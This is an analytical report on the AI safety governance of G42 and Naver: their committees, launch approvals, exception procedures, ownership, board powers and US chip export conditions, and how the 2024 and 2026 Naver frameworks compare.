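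The second body evaluates and approves sensitive, high-risk and frontier uses of AI before deployment. G42 introduces it as the Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, but elsewhere in the same document uses the names RAI (responsible AI) Frontier Model & Sensitive Use Case Committee and, in a workflow chart, Frontier Governance Committee. All three names almost certainly refer to the same committee.

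This frontier committee appears to have replaced the governance board. In October, G42 gave it responsibility for "model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response", which are almost exactly the board's tasks in the website summary. But G42 did not announce a replacement, and the two bodies may have different members. If the committee is the successor, it gained a power of approval that the board lacked, though mainly over "use cases", which are particular applications such as a hospital using a language model to summarise notes. The framework's thresholds apply to models, and a single model can have hundreds of uses. Approving each use gives G42 closer control over what its customers do, but it works badly if G42 publishes the weights and no longer knows who is using the model.

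The third body, the RAI Review Committee, evaluates and approves AI products and systems across the group. It can recommend changes, ask for more safeguards and, "in extreme cases", halt projects that pose unacceptable risks or fail to meet ethical standards. This is the most explicit power to stop a project that G42 has given any safety body. G42 says the committee is independent and has no conflicts of interest with any team in the group, but it doesn't disclose who the members are or who appoints and can remove them, so outsiders can't verify this. The committee also has to support the teams whose products it reviews, which probably improves its assessments but may make it more awkward to refuse approval.

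Finally, the Responsible AI Team does the daily work. G42 wants it to include ethicists, lawyers, technical researchers and programme managers. The team assesses risks, advises product teams and tracks whether they reduce the risks it has found. It is also responsible for "signing off on projects and greenlighting these as AI initiatives". In each business unit, RAI Ambassadors carry out risk assessments for the team and communicate with it directly. The unit's leaders appoint these ambassadors, so the first person to judge a project's risks may report to the manager who wants the project to succeed.

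### Three bodies that approve

Three of these bodies have some approval power over the same model. The Review Committee approves products before deployment, the frontier committee approves frontier and sensitive uses, and the Responsible AI Team signs off on projects. In G42's workflow chart, both committees review a system and someone must sign off on it before it goes live, but the chart doesn't specify who.

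The team's approval may allow a project to begin, while the committees' approval allows it to launch. This reading would fit the word "greenlighting" and leave little conflict. Alternatively, the committees may only advise the team, which makes the decision. G42 writes that both committees "inform" the team of their assessments, which sounds more like advice. In that case, the team could release a finished model it thought was safe enough even if the Review Committee had rejected it. G42's rule for the pre-development stage supports the first reading, because a refusal by either committee is enough to stop a project at that stage, but G42 hasn't written an equally explicit rule for launches.

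It is also unclear who approves changes to the framework. Under the framework, the Executive Leadership Committee approves amendments. But in October, G42 gave the Executive Council final approval of responsible-AI policies and listed the framework among them, without mentioning the Executive Leadership Committee. The two bodies may have largely the same members, but G42 has not published who sits on the council.

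Loose drafting may explain some of the confusion. One of the council's tasks is "removing disincentives for neglecting RAI governance steps", which literally means ending the penalties for ignoring those steps. G42 obviously meant the opposite. The slip is harmless in itself, but it is a reason not to read the October document as a precise allocation of powers.

### One model from first assessment to launch

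Suppose that a G42 company plans a new Arabic language model, which may turn out to be unusually good at biology. Putting the framework and the October procedures together gives the following path:

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-development assessment | The developers set out the intended use, the people it affects and the likely risks | The Review Committee or, for a frontier model, either committee |
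| Project sign-off (timing unclear) | The Responsible AI Team decides whether to approve the project | The Responsible AI Team |
| Development | G42 tests for dangerous abilities and checks its security | Not specified, though G42 must pause if security falls short |
| Pre-deployment assessment | Testers attack the model and look for failures, and independent teams evaluate high-risk and frontier models | The relevant review committee, apparently by withholding approval |
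| Launch | G42 compares the safeguards with the level that the framework requires | Not specified, though G42 must restrict deployment if they fall short |
| Phased release | Trusted users receive a frontier model first | Not specified, though full release must wait for "exhaustive risk assessments" |

The committees' power to stop a project is clearest at the first review, before training. If a committee finds the risk too high, the developers must work with the Responsible AI Team to reduce it, and if they can't, "the project does not proceed". Refusing a project at this stage costs little because G42 has not yet paid for training. But this is also when the committees have the least information, since they can examine the planned data and uses but not the finished model's abilities. If the model's skill in biology becomes apparent only during testing, G42 will already have spent the money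 and may have customers waiting.

How G42 classifies a model largely determines which checks it gets. Only frontier models and sensitive uses go to the frontier committee, and independent teams separately evaluate only high-risk, "edge" and frontier models. G42 doesn't say who classifies models or whether the independent teams come from outside the company. If a business unit could get its model classed as ordinary, it would avoid the most demanding checks, although the Review Committee would still see the model.

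The Review Committee's power to halt a project does not seem to be limited to a particular stage, so it could presumably also step in during development. After launch, the committee investigates incidents and recommends corrective action, and under the framework G42 may restrict access to a model inside or outside the company. These measures would help little once G42 had published a model's weights, which the framework allows for models with minimal dangerous abilities.

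G42 applies a similar process to AI that it buys. Staff work through a checklist of more than forty questions, including ones about training data, testing and legal compliance, and the review committees must approve the purchase. If the committees cannot see enough of a system's risks, G42 doesn't buy it. G42 has published no equivalent rule for stopping one of its own models because of a lack of evidence.

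### Exceptions under the enterprise risk rules

A G42 business leader who expects to break the responsible-AI policy must get explicit approval in advance. G42 considers the request under its Enterprise Risk Management Framework, the group's general rules for handling business risks. When it grants a temporary exception, it sets a deadline for complying and makes someone responsible for meeting it.

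Such a procedure is useful because people under deadline pressure are likely to break some rules anyway, and a formal request at least records the decision and who made it. An expiry date also makes it harder for a temporary exception to become permanent by neglect.

The main weakness is that G42 doesn't disclose who grants exceptions. It might be a risk committee, a senior executive or Peng Xiao. G42 also doesn't mention any role for the Review Committee or the frontier committee in granting them, so a business leader could perhaps get the risk managers to approve something the safety reviewers had refused. People who manage general business risks are used to weighing delays against other dangers, but they may know much less about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

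How far an exception could reach is also unclear. The policy contains 23 initiatives, including the frontier framework, the committees, risk assessments and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Read broadly, the procedure would let a business leader ask to launch before the final assessment was complete. G42 did not state in the October document that the framework's rules on restricting and pausing are mandatory and allow no exceptions, though that would be a sensible position.

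### The chief executive and the directors

G42's October document neither expressly gives Peng Xiao the right to overrule a committee nor prevents him from doing so. The Executive Council's authority comes from the chief executive, who could presumably withdraw it. The Review Committee is supposed to be independent of the teams whose work it reviews. This helps it resist pressure from product managers, but doesn't make it independent of the head of the group.

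The board of directors could provide a check. The Executive Council reports to the directors, makes recommendations where appropriate and reports to shareholders as required. But G42 lists this duty together with the council's work on staff roles and incentives, so the directors may never hear about a dispute over a particular model. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework does not mention a directors' committee to oversee these risks. OpenAI's directors can reverse a release decision, but G42 described no such power for its own directors in October.

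An employee who thinks managers have ignored a safety finding can report it through G42 Voice, an anonymous hotline run by an outside provider. But under the framework, serious breaches go to the Executive Leadership Committee, which is a poor arrangement if members of that committee approved the launch. At Anthropic, by contrast, at least one director receives any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

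### Audits, later versions and the people in post

G42 promised three annual checks in its framework. Internal auditors would verify that it was following its policy, and outside auditors that it was complying with the framework. A separate external review would consider whether the framework was adequate. This review may be the most valuable of the three, since a company can fully comply with thresholds that are too lax.

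In October 2025 the outside audit was still a plan. G42 wrote that it "will conduct" such audits annually, but did not name an auditor or give a date. The framework was then eight months old, and a first annual audit would have been due around February 2026. G42 did not commit to publishing the results, so it could carry out the audits as promised without outsiders learning whether anyone had followed the rules.

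G42 promised to publish a transparency report every year. The October document was the first, so the second would be due around October 2026. The first report mostly describes procedures. One of its few figures on practice is that 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics. It contains no results of dangerous-capability tests for any G42 model and no example of a project that a committee stopped. The government of the United Arab Emirates may know more, since G42 said in the framework that it would share more detailed information with the government.

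As of May 2026, G42's download page for the framework did not mention a revised version. The framework assigns oversight of frontier models to the governance board, but the October document assigns it to the frontier committee. An outside auditor would have to establish which body was in charge before checking whether it had done its job.

G42 also didn't name the people on its new committees. The only person it names in the October document is Peng Xiao, who wrote the foreword, so readers can't tell from it whether Jackson and Trafton moved to the frontier committee, or whether that committee's leader also runs a company that builds the models under review.

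## Abu Dhabi's ownership, Microsoft's stake and other Gulf developers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs G42, and in 2022 he controlled most of its shares. He is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the emirate's council on AI. He could probably get a model released after G42's safety committees had rejected it, or stop one they had approved. Microsoft, which has a seat on the board, and the US government, which controls G42's supply of advanced chips, also have some influence over the company. But their publicly known demands concern security and China much more than what G42's models can do.

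### The shareholders

G42 is a private company and doesn't publish how much each shareholder owns. The best evidence of who controls it is a form Tahnoon filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2022. He had to file it because G42 had bought more than a tenth of an American biotechnology company. He declared that G42's majority shareholder was a company in Royal Group and that he was the group's ultimate beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns it through any intermediate companies.

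G42 has at least three minority shareholders. Khan reports in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42* that Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies, agreed to take its stake in 2020 in a deal that gave G42 two of Mubadala's technology businesses. The American private equity firm Silver Lake also holds shares, according to the business publication MEED. Microsoft's 2024 investment came after Tahnoon filed the form and may have diluted his holding, but G42 has not disclosed by how much.

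The state's known stake in G42 is a minority one, and the controlling stake belonged to a member of the ruling family who holds several of the state's most powerful offices. Calling G42 state-owned is therefore not quite accurate. The distinction matters because he would keep the shares if he lost an office.

Tahnoon may sell some of his shares in G42. In July 2026, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If they sold a majority stake, the points below about Tahnoon's power as an owner would apply to the buyer.

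### Seven directors

The Abu Dhabi Media Office listed G42's directors in November 2025. Apart from Tahnoon, the directors with senior posts in Abu Dhabi's government and its companies are Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chief executive of Mubadala, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's Department of Finance. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Egon Durban, co-chief executive of Silver Lake, come from American shareholders. The other two are Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and the lawyer Martin Edelman.

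All seven directors have another tie to G42, its shareholders or the government. Smith and Durban could object to a launch, but they could not block it with two of the seven votes. Their companies may have negotiated a veto over some decisions, as large investors often do, but G42 has not disclosed one.

*American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes Edelman as G42's general counsel, a job that came with a seat on the February 2025 governance board. Edelman had also signed the 2022 form on Tahnoon's behalf, under a power of attorney. One of the four people overseeing G42's most capable models therefore seems to have been a company director who had also acted for its controlling owner. Someone in that position can warn those at the top very quickly, but is not well placed to resist the owner.

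Tahnoon's public offices overlap with the business. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) describes him as overseeing national security, sovereign wealth and AI investments. In October 2026 he chaired a meeting of Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الذكاء الاصطناعي والتكنولوجيا المتقدمة* (2026). Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Khaled bin Mohamed, is his deputy on the council. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, as Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) reported that month. In November he led a board meeting of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, according to Al-Ittihad's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثاني لمجلس إدارة جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار* (2026).

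These posts can change at short notice, so older lists of Tahnoon's offices are unreliable. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Builds a New Deal Machine Around Its Crown Prince* (2026) reported that a new fund under the crown prince had absorbed a sovereign investor worth $263 billion, apparently ADQ, which Tahnoon had chaired.

### What a controlling owner can do to a committee

A majority owner that dislikes a safety committee's decisions rarely needs to overrule it openly. It could work through the directors and the chief executive to replace the committee's members or merge it with another body, which would look to outsiders like an ordinary reorganisation. G42 apparently replaced its governance board within eight months of announcing it. There is no sign that a dispute was the reason, but G42 did not have to explain the change.

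The owner can also influence the result through the budget. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, computing power and time. If the owner pays for only a few basic tests, the committee is more likely to conclude that the model is safe, and its members may sincerely believe it.

The owner's strategy can also leave a committee with little to decide. In November 2025 the directors discussed computing, cloud services and AI agents for healthcare, finance and government. G42 is building a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI, according to the company release *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* (AAP). OpenAI has its own process for deciding whether the models it runs there are safe enough. If G42 mostly hosts other companies' models, its frontier committee will have few G42 models to compare with the framework's thresholds,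 however strong its powers. If Abu Dhabi instead decides that it needs a national flagship model by a certain date, the committee could have to go against the wishes of the government as well as G42's managers.

A rich and patient owner can also make caution easier. G42 doesn't have to satisfy stock market investors every quarter, and Tahnoon could afford to shelve a model that cost a great deal to train. Any product manager would find it hard to defy a committee that had his support, but he could withdraw that support.

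### Microsoft's seat and the assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Smith joined the board as part of the deal. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, US officials worried that Chinese buyers could obtain advanced chips through the Middle East, and G42 was a focus of that concern because of its historic ties to China. G42 had already said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Peng Xiao said in December 2023, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). G42 removed its Huawei equipment, which The Next Web presents as a condition of Microsoft's investment.

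The two companies also made an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They have not published the full text. In their public summary, they promised to comply with laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The public details mostly concern the protection of chips and technology, checks on customers, and China.

"Responsible AI" could cover dangerous capabilities, so the unpublished text may contain something on model safety. But no public term sets a capability threshold, requires tests before a release or lets Microsoft block one. If an unpublished term does, it could be stronger than anything in G42's safety framework, because Microsoft could enforce it, whereas the framework is voluntary.

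Smith's seat gives him access to information. G42's Executive Council reports to the directors, so he might hear of a serious dispute over a model. However, as a director he owes his duties to G42, and Microsoft's rule that its executive officers approve deployments presumably doesn't cover models that G42 builds and releases itself. Microsoft could refuse to offer such a model on its cloud, but G42 could still publish the weights elsewhere.

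Microsoft has a commercial reason to oppose a risky G42 launch, because it has a director on G42's board and a disaster involving a G42 model would embarrass it. But the Abu Dhabi Media Office put Microsoft's strategic investment at $15.2 billion, and with that much at stake, Microsoft may prefer not to quarrel with the chairman over a launch.

### The conditions on American chips

G42 needs American chips for its largest projects, and the US government has approved their export in stages. The Senate Banking Democrats describe a preliminary deal in May 2025. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* covers the first licences that autumn, which reportedly excluded G42. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported G42's approval in November. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) temporarily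 removed the need for individual licences.

| Date | What the US allowed | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary plan for 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42 | Details still open |
| October 2025 | First licences, for American companies such as Oracle | None for G42, which had no licence |
| November 2025 | Chips equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for G42, and the same for Saudi Arabia's Humain | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
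| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or successfully apply again |

G42 says its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, will govern how it deploys the chips. It developed the system itself and had it approved under US Commerce Department guidelines, according to the release as published by AI Spectrum India. In February 2026 G42 also built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, The Next Web reported. It announced a compute framework the same month, which may be the same project. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee are suspicious of the framework because they think it lets G42 shape the standards for its own future chip purchases.

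This kind of monitoring might reveal missing chips or unauthorised customers using them, but it would not show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

The July rule contains no condition on model safety. Companies that want approval apply to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which considers American national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's compliance record. The Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to the chips, but they don't require anyone to test a model before its release.

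Washington could make outside testing of G42's strongest models a condition of the company's approval. This would probably get results faster than an international declaration, because the approval is temporary and G42 badly wants to keep it. Enforcing the condition might be harder. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the bureau's chief considered enforcement understaffed, and assessing models would take different skills from tracking chips.

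### What the UAE government learns and what it can stop

In its safety framework, G42 promised to give the UAE government more detailed information than it gives the public, in line with the Seoul commitments. This could be a useful check if officials received the full test results and had specialists to scrutinize them. G42 has not said which department receives the information, whether it arrives before a launch, or whether anyone has to reply.

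G42 promised to inform the government but did not promise to wait for permission. No UAE body is publicly known to have formal power to approve or block the release of a general-purpose model. The Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council would be an obvious candidate, but its public role is to develop policy and plan research, infrastructure and investment, which gives it reasons to promote AI as well as to restrain it.

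The lack of a formal power may make little difference in an emergency, because Tahnoon could stop a launch as chairman or owner, or use his influence as national security adviser. His brother Mohamed bin Zayed, the president, could presumably overrule him. But a few people decide whether to use these powers, and they don't have to hear from an assessor at G42 or publish their reasons.

If G42 kept its promise to inform the government by sending a worrying test result to the national security adviser or the AI council, the result would go to a body led by G42's own chairman. Other officials might see it too, and some might know more about weapons than anyone at G42. But they would be questioning a decision by a company whose chairman is their superior.

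### Falcon, MBZUAI and Humain

The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government through its Advanced Technology Research Council. The institute signed the Seoul commitments, but by December 2025 it had not published a framework that named who decides whether a Falcon model has crossed a threshold. It may well have internal rules on this. The question is important for the institute because it publishes the weights of many Falcon models.

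Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public university in Abu Dhabi that also builds language models. Al Mubarak, the Mubadala chief executive on G42's board, chairs its trustees. The university didn't sign the Seoul commitments and was not among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR counted. University researchers have more freedom to publish than a company's employees, and possibly more freedom to criticise a release. But a committee that reviews academic research doesn't necessarily consider what other people could do with a finished model.

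MBZUAI, Microsoft and G42 set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. G42 says the foundation is independent of its founders. G42 presents it as a centre for research and better industry practice and gives it no part in approving models, though it could become a credible outside assessor.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and the company. Humain builds the Arabic ALLaM models, but much of its business is computing. It aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Humain was founded after the Seoul summit and has not signed the commitments. It was also missing from METR's count. As at G42, the chairman has more political power than any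 internal committee could have.

G42 is the most open of the four about its safety procedures, so outsiders can see the gaps and overlaps in its committees. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* called it one of the first AI companies in the Middle East to publish a safety framework.

### Do the state and the Americans add scrutiny?

There is a reasonable case that the safety committee has powerful people above it who might take its side, which few such committees have. A national security adviser has good reasons to fear a model that helps people make biological weapons or attack power stations, and can act without waiting for a new law. Microsoft has a director who can ask difficult questions, and the US government can threaten to withhold chips.

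Comparing G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute gives this view a little support. Both are in Abu Dhabi and made the same promise at Seoul, but only G42, which had an American investor and needed American approval, had published a framework by the end of 2025. However, this is only one pair of organisations, and G42 also had more foreign customers to reassure and help from METR and SaferAI.

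Humain's case is evidence against giving Washington much of the credit for G42's safety framework. The US approved as many chips for Humain as for G42 on the same day, though METR found no safety framework from Humain. Unless the undisclosed requirements include something similar, the US government was not demanding one.

The state's interests may also conflict with a safety committee's. G42's framework treats the ability to automate powerful cyberattacks as a danger, but a security service might want that ability. The Associated Press noted in 2024 that G42 had faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app identified as spyware. Because of this possible conflict, a committee should not have to rely on Tahnoon, the national security adviser, to enforce a finding about cyberattacks, although the allegations don't show that he would override one.

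American officials may not be neutral either. The Senate Banking Democrats report that Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and that Peng Xiao and Edelman joined its board. They suspect, but have not proved, that the investment bought favourable treatment. Even if there was no bargain, it is uncomfortable that the president's family had a business partner whose company needed chip approvals from the Trump administration.

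The state and the Americans probably make G42 more careful about where its chips go and who uses them. There is much less evidence that they make it more careful about releasing models. An assessor who objected to a launch would need the support of someone with power over Peng Xiao, most likely the owner, who may want the launch.

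## Naver: final decisions by the board of directors

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine and builds the HyperCLOVA X language models, gives its board of directors the final decision on AI safety. Directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 have a less direct role. Naver's board has this authority under both the company's June 2024 safety framework and the rewritten version from July 2026.

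Naver's directors decide only the cases that managers send them, and under the rewritten framework no finding obliges Naver to hold a product back. Neither framework mentions the chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, who makes most of the decisions that do not reach the directors.

### The chain of June 2024

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) on 17 June 2024, less than a month after signing the Seoul commitments. Under the framework, the Future AI Center brought different teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems. A risk management working group then chose which of these risks to raise with the board of directors. The board, or its risk management committee, made the final decision. Unlike G42's governance board, this committee consists of company directors.

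The Future AI Center reported directly to Choi and had about 100 staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. It worked on both developing HyperCLOVA X and managing the model's risks, and its head, Ha Jung-woo, also ran the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud. The people who raised concerns about a model therefore also had reasons to want it to succeed. Andrew Jackson was in a similar position at G42, but at Naver people outside the development work made the final decision.

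Naver described each body in one sentence. It did not name the working group's members or explain how they should choose which issues to escalate.

### Quarterly tests and a sixfold trigger

The 2024 framework covered two kinds of danger: loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, for example to develop biochemical weapons.

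To assess the risk of losing control of AI, Naver sorted systems into three classes by technological level: hyperscale, frontier and future AI. It aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Larger models usually perform better, so Naver allowed training compute to stand in for performance. It would therefore evaluate a new model early if the model took six times as much compute to train as the previous one.

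This rule sets when to run a test but not which result would be too dangerous, so it isn't a capability threshold. The directors would have had to judge a worrying result without a standard set in advance. Training compute is also an imperfect warning sign, because fine-tuning a model or giving it tools can make it much more capable with little extra training. The quarterly tests would probably have caught such changes, but up to three months late.

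Naver also didn't specify who assigns a model to a class. This mattered because it set no evaluation schedule for the hyperscale class, and in the same document it called its own Korean-centred model "hyperscale". Read literally, this could have exempted the company's main model from the quarterly tests. Naver was probably using the word loosely, since a framework with that exemption would have had little purpose.

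### The cells that stopped a deployment

For misuse, Naver used a four-cell matrix. Assessors had to ask whether a system had a general or special purpose, and how much it needed safety guardrails.

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy and monitor | Withhold deployment until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

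Naver could still release a general-purpose model in the right-hand column once it had reduced the risks, but it could not release a special-purpose system in that column. It thought such cases might arise only "in theory". Naver took a softer position when it announced the framework. It said it would withhold any system needing extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until the risks were low enough, which implies that every refusal could be temporary.

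An assessor who placed a model in the right-hand column of the matrix could cite a written rule against deploying it as it was. A manager who wanted to launch it would have had to dispute the placement, add safeguards or persuade the directors to make an exception. The placement was still a matter of judgement, because Naver did not say how to measure whether the need for guardrails was high or low.

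Stelling and colleagues based their low score for Naver's risk governance on this first framework, so it doesn't reflect the changes of 2026.

### Three layers in version 2.0

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, names the board of directors as "the final decision-making body" for the AI safety matters it covers. The framework arranges the company in three layers. Service operations teams, the first layer, apply the framework as they plan and run services and develop models, following guidance from the AI Safety Center. The second layer consists of the centre, the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer and the risk management working group. The board and its risk management committee form the third.

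Naver created the AI Safety Center in March 2026 and placed it under the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer. Yoo Bong-seok, who previously headed the policy and risk management division, took that post on 1 February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*. Digital Today described Yoo's job as overseeing company-wide policy and the risk management system.

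This looks like an improvement on the Future AI Center. Yoo doesn't appear to run research or products, which fits the EU Code's model arrangement for a monitoring executive. Naver says the AI Safety Center "maintains its independence" while it supports and trains the service teams. But it doesn't explain who appoints the centre's head, whether that person can go straight to the directors, or whether a launch must wait if a service team rejects the centre's advice.

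The centre and the service teams work together through a process called CHEC 2.0, short for Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations. Naver introduced the first version in 2022 so that teams would reconsider their AI services in light of the company's ethics principles. The new version adds safety and runs from planning a service to evaluating it after launch. According to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026), Naver had already used it to review the safety of AI Tab, a service it unveiled in June, from design to launch.

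CHEC 2.0 is a consultation. It probably catches many problems early, when they are easy to fix, and a team may be more open with a colleague who helps than with one who can refuse permission. But Naver can launch a service without the centre's approval. G42's Review Committee can halt a project in extreme cases, while Naver gives its centre no comparable power.

Version 2.0 also leaves out the fourth responsibility in the EU Code, assurance. Naver's board has an audit committee, but the framework doesn't require it or any outside auditor to check whether the three layers are doing their jobs. Naver promises to seek advice from independent experts in its safety evaluations and "key decision-making processes". These experts could improve a decision, but they might not learn of a case that managers had kept from the directors.

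### From frontier models to services

The two frameworks keep the directors in the same place but give them quite different things to decide.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially frontier models | Services that may combine several models |
| Dangers covered | Loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons | Harm to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
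| Timing of evaluations | Every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Who chooses what reaches the directors | Risk management working group | Not stated, though the working group remains |
| Final decision | Board or risk management committee | Board, with the risk management committee |

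Naver has good reasons to look at services. The same model may be harmless when it summarises restaurant reviews and risky when it gives medical advice. Naver also increasingly combines its own models with those of other companies, and testing each model separately can miss problems that appear only when they work together. According to Lee, Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, told the AI Safety Seoul Forum that the challenge now includes designing services for tens of millions of people. Naver's main business is search and shopping, so most harm to its users will probably come from ordinary failures in such services.

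But some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can guide a novice through making a toxin, so can every service built on it, unless safeguards prevent this. Version 2.0 doesn't mention biochemical weapons, loss of control or the sixfold trigger. Its category of harm to the life and safety of "members of society" is broad enough to include weapons, but no rule requires assessors to check for weapons risks.

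Reviewing services also works poorly for models that Naver might publish or build for others. In 2024, Naver planned to work with foreign governments and companies to develop "sovereign AI", meaning models suited to a particular country's language and culture. A partner could use such a model in services that Naver never sees. The AI Safety Center could examine the model first, because its remit covers everything from the model to the service, but the matrix in version 2.0 classifies only services.

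### A matrix without a refusal

Under the new matrix, Naver first checks whether a service falls in a special domain, meaning an area of high-impact AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. If a service in a special domain could have a high impact on people, Naver applies the matrix's strictest response, which is to conduct an impact assessment before launch and keep evaluating the service afterwards.

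Naver's matrix requires suitable safety measures in advance for special-domain services with a low impact and for general services with a broad scope or a high expected impact. For a general service with a narrow scope and a low impact, Naver takes basic measures and deals with problems after launch. A general chatbot with tens of millions of users would therefore need safety measures in advance, but the matrix doesn't require an impact assessment before launch. Elsewhere in the framework, though, Naver promises assessments before and after launch without limiting them to special domains.

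No cell in the matrix requires Naver to withhold a service, and the matrix doesn't specify what should happen if the pre-launch assessment finds a serious danger. The nearest thing to a pass mark is in a separate passage on safety evaluations, where Naver writes that it uses the results to "determine whether the service meets our safety standards". A service that failed would presumably not launch until the team had fixed it. However, Naver doesn't publish the standards, say who decides whether a service meets them, or rule out launching one that doesn't.

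Version 2.0 has probably replaced the first framework, since Naver now calls the first a "beta" and describes the three layers as an advance on the earlier governance structure. But Naver has not expressly withdrawn the first framework, and the cover of the copy on its website names as its manager the AI Safety Center, which didn't exist in 2024. It could therefore be argued that the old cells still apply to models and the new ones to services.

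Version 2.0 includes no amendment procedure and no record that the directors approved the new matrix. If the AI Safety Center can rewrite the matrix with Yoo's agreement, managers can remove a rule that the directors might have wanted to enforce.

### What remains for the directors

The directors can still decide whether to accept a risk, require more safeguards or stop a launch, but they no longer have a written presumption against launching the most dangerous systems. If the AI Safety Center reported that a chatbot gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, the default under the 2024 matrix would have been to hold it back until it was safe. Now the directors would have to decide without that default. Naver's Seoul promise would be little help, because it depends on thresholds that version 2.0 doesn't set.

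Naver's board regulations, last amended in March 2026, give directors general powers that could fill the gap. The board decides important business matters and supervises how each director carries out their duties. If it fears that a director is breaking the law or acting in a clearly improper way, it can demand documents and an explanation, and call for the work to stop or change. It also appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so the chief executive would find it hard to ignore a resolution against a launch.

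However, the regulations list many matters that need a board resolution, such as large investments, important contracts and significant new businesses, but not AI safety or product releases. The chair can add any matter they consider necessary. Matters below the listed thresholds go to the chief executive, Choi, who may refer them to the board if they seem important enough. A new AI model might count as a significant new business, but an upgrade to an existing one probably wouldn't. Choi therefore normally makes the final decision on a release, unless a separate committee guideline requires otherwise.

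If the directors reject a proposal outright, nobody may bring it back to the board in the same business year. They can instead order important changes and must then vote again at the next meeting. For a model with inadequate safeguards, ordering changes is close to the old instruction to withhold deployment until Naver had done more. It would be wiser than rejection if the directors think a model needs a few weeks of work, since a rejection in February could keep the proposal off their agenda until the following January.

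### The risk management committee

The risk management committee can make decisions on the board's behalf, so its independence matters. In a 2023 letter, Choi told shareholders that four of the board's five committees consisted entirely of independent directors, all but the committee for environmental, social and governance matters. This implies that the risk management committee had only independent members at the time.

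The board as a whole has become less independent since 2023, when five of its seven directors, including the chair, were independent. Digital Today reported that the board was moving to three inside and four outside directors in March 2026, with the chief financial officer taking a seat. The chair is now Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, who sees the role as supporting managers in "bold challenges", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Return of CEO Lee Hae-jin*.

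The outside directors still have a majority of one if everyone attends. But the board regulations require three-fifths of the directors to be present, or five of the seven, so the four outside directors cannot hold a valid meeting by themselves. This weakens their majority, although the inside directors have a duty to attend and a boycott over a product launch would be extraordinary.

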